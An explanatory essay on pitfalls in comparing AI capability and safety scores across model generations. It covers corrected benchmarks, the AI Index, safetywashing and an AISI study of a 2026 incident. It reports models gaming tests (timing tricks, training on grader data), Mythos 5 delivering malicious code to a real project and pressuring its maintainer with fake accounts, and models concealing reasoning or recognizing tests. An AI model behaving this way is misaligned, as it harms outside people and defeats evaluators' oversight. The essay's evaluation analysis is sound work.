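Developers usually print older models' scores next to a new model's, and sometimes correct the older scores. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that limited models to 200,000 tokens of text at a time, even if they could handle a million. It reran Claude Opus 4.6 on its research tasks and published the updated scores in Mythos Preview's system card. The card also warns that scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, may differ from those published earlier because the grader had marked some successful attempts as failures.

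Such corrections matter to anyone who collects scores from successive cards. Suppose a developer's February card gives model A 60%, and its April card corrects this to 66% and gives model B 75%. If you take each model's score from its own card, the gain appears to be 15 points, but the April card alone shows the correct gain of 9. The newest card is therefore the best source for the models it includes. Models too old to appear in it keep their uncorrected scores.

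Even within one card, the reader may have to choose between two scores for the older model. On a task that involves making a program run faster, the Mythos Preview card gives these results:

| Model and scaffold | Best speedup |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, standard | 252-fold |
| Opus 4.6, standard | 190-fold |
| Opus 4.6, experimental | 427-fold |
| Mythos Preview, standard | 399-fold |

With the standard scaffold, Mythos Preview achieved twice the speedup of Opus 4.6, but less than Opus 4.6 achieved with the experimental scaffold. Each figure is the best of several attempts, so it depends partly on luck and on the number of attempts.

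Newer models may also require checks that older ones did not. In one test, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the timed part of the program. In another, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these tests before. It excluded the runs with such problems and had people check the best results, since otherwise cheating would have looked like progress in research ability.

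### The AI Index's yearly charts

Stanford's AI Index builds its yearly charts from the best score reported on each benchmark each year. Its summary chart divides these scores by a human baseline so that different tests fit on one axis. A line that crosses 100% shows only that a model scored higher than the particular group of people used as the baseline for that test, and these groups differ from test to test.

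The best published score on SWE-bench rose 67.3 points, from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. The first score comes from a simple setup that retrieved some files and asked Claude 2 to write a repair. OpenAI announced the second for o3 in December 2024, when scaffolds were much better. The chart correctly shows how the best published result changed, but it can't separate the effect of better models from that of better scaffolds. Because it uses each year's best score, any selection by developers also affects the trend.

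### Safety scores that follow capability

Safety benchmarks have the same problems, and it is often less clear what a better score means. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined each model's results on ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, the weighted sum that best captured the differences between models. It then measured how closely safety benchmark results followed that score.

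Scores on some tests of ethics and truthfulness correlated strongly with capability, while scores on some tests of social bias correlated much less. On tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models scored as less safe. A developer could therefore present a higher score on one of the ethics or truthfulness tests as progress in safety, even if the model had only become more capable. The paper's title, "Safetywashing", refers to this practice.

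Many newer safety tests measure agents' actions rather than their knowledge, and on these tests greater capability can make the results worse. Suppose a model attempts a harmful act in 40% of runs but succeeds in only 5% of those attempts. It does harm in 2% of runs. If its successor attempts the act just as often but succeeds 75% of the time, the rate rises to 30%. The successor is more dangerous only because it is more capable.

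### Fewer attacks and more suspicion

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared such behavior across model generations after an incident in July 2026. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how, during a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

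Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, first replayed the incident with simulated tools. They stopped the record just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, replaced the earlier steps with a summary, and let various models continue. They also added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, and in 3 of 25 when the summary also had a section telling it not to attack. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. Every model faced the same situation, but Mythos 5 had created it, and some of the other models might never have reached it.

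The researchers therefore also built 100 new simulated scenarios, in which each model attempted a hacking challenge with a defined target. They counted how often it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
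| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |

The fall from 60% to 1% or less among Claude models is far too large to be chance. A change of scenarios can't explain it either, because all the models were tested on the same ones. The main remaining explanations are that later models behave better and that they recognize the test.

AISI used two methods to measure whether the models recognized the exercise as a test of alignment (whether a model acts as intended). It searched their written reasoning for that suspicion, and it asked them afterward what the exercise was for. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but identified the exercise as an alignment test 45% of the time when asked. The newer Claude models raised it in their reasoning much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they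 can't confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer models behaved better.

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to look only at runs in which the model voiced no suspicion. Suppose a new model voices suspicion in 200 of 300 runs and attacks only once, in one of the other 100. Its attack rate in those 100 runs is 1%. If recognition were the only reason for the improvement, that rate should still be near 60%. A rate of 1% would be strong evidence of better conduct, if the model wrote down its suspicions whenever it had them.

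Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reported that Opus 4.6 voiced this suspicion less than Opus 4.5. But other analyses suggested that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without writing this down, so a fall in voiced suspicion doesn't prove that models recognize tests less often. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioral tests. This happened most in the scenarios that matter most for safety, such as those about resisting shutdown.

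A stronger experiment would keep the task the same and vary how easily the model can tell it is being tested. If the model attacks more often when the surroundings look more realistic, its low attack rate in the original test was partly due to recognizing the test.

Bad behavior can also become harder to detect from one generation to the next. In an earlier sabotage study, UK AISI looked at cases in which a model continued sabotage it had already reasoned about. Mythos Preview's private reasoning conflicted with what it told the user in 65% of these cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An evaluator who read only the messages to the user would have missed more of the newer model's sabotage and might have reported an improvement.

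### Why the OpenAI models' attack rate rose

Among the OpenAI models, attempted deliveries rose from 0% to 7% and then 32%. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. A model that treats its environment as fake may attack more freely than it would in actual use, so the 32% may be too high. AISI points out, though, that the attacks went beyond the instructions even if the exercise was simulated.

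Ability probably matters as well. When GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise. Both models have a completed-attack rate of 0%, but GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks that it never delivered, and Opus 5.5 did not. Counting these earlier steps therefore shows a difference in conduct that the completion rate doesn't measure.

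The 8% for Opus 4.8 is also uncertain because in 153 of its 200 runs, the model's reasoning was so long that it ran out of room before reaching the step limit. With more room it might have attacked more often, so the rise from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 may be partly due to the test conditions.

### When safety tests change

AISI gave every model the same scenarios, but developers often revise their safety tests between releases. Anthropic, for example, added harder tests of safeguards in the system card for Opus 4.6. If each model's card reports only results on the test current at the time, a newer model can seem to refuse harmful requests less often than its predecessor, even if it would refuse more of the same requests. To compare the two models, the developer has to run the older one on the new test too, as with capability benchmarks that replace their items.

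The wording of a question can change the result. In AISI's replay, six of seven models often continued the attack in situations where they answered, when asked separately, that it would harm a real person. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear conflict between answers and actions. Mythos 5.1 showed a clear conflict with the first question but at most a slight one with the second. If the evaluators had used the first question for Mythos 5 and the second for Mythos 5.1, the newer model would have seemed more consistent than it was on the first question.

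Claims about how models rank are easier to support. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic called it the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit of behavior, where it did better than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a variety of measures. AISI tested three of these four models in its scenarios, and Opus 5 again did best, with an attack rate of 1%, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for Mythos 5. The agreement is useful because AISI's scenarios came from outside Anthropic. But if Opus 5 recognizes tests more often than the older models do, both comparisons could wrongly favor it.
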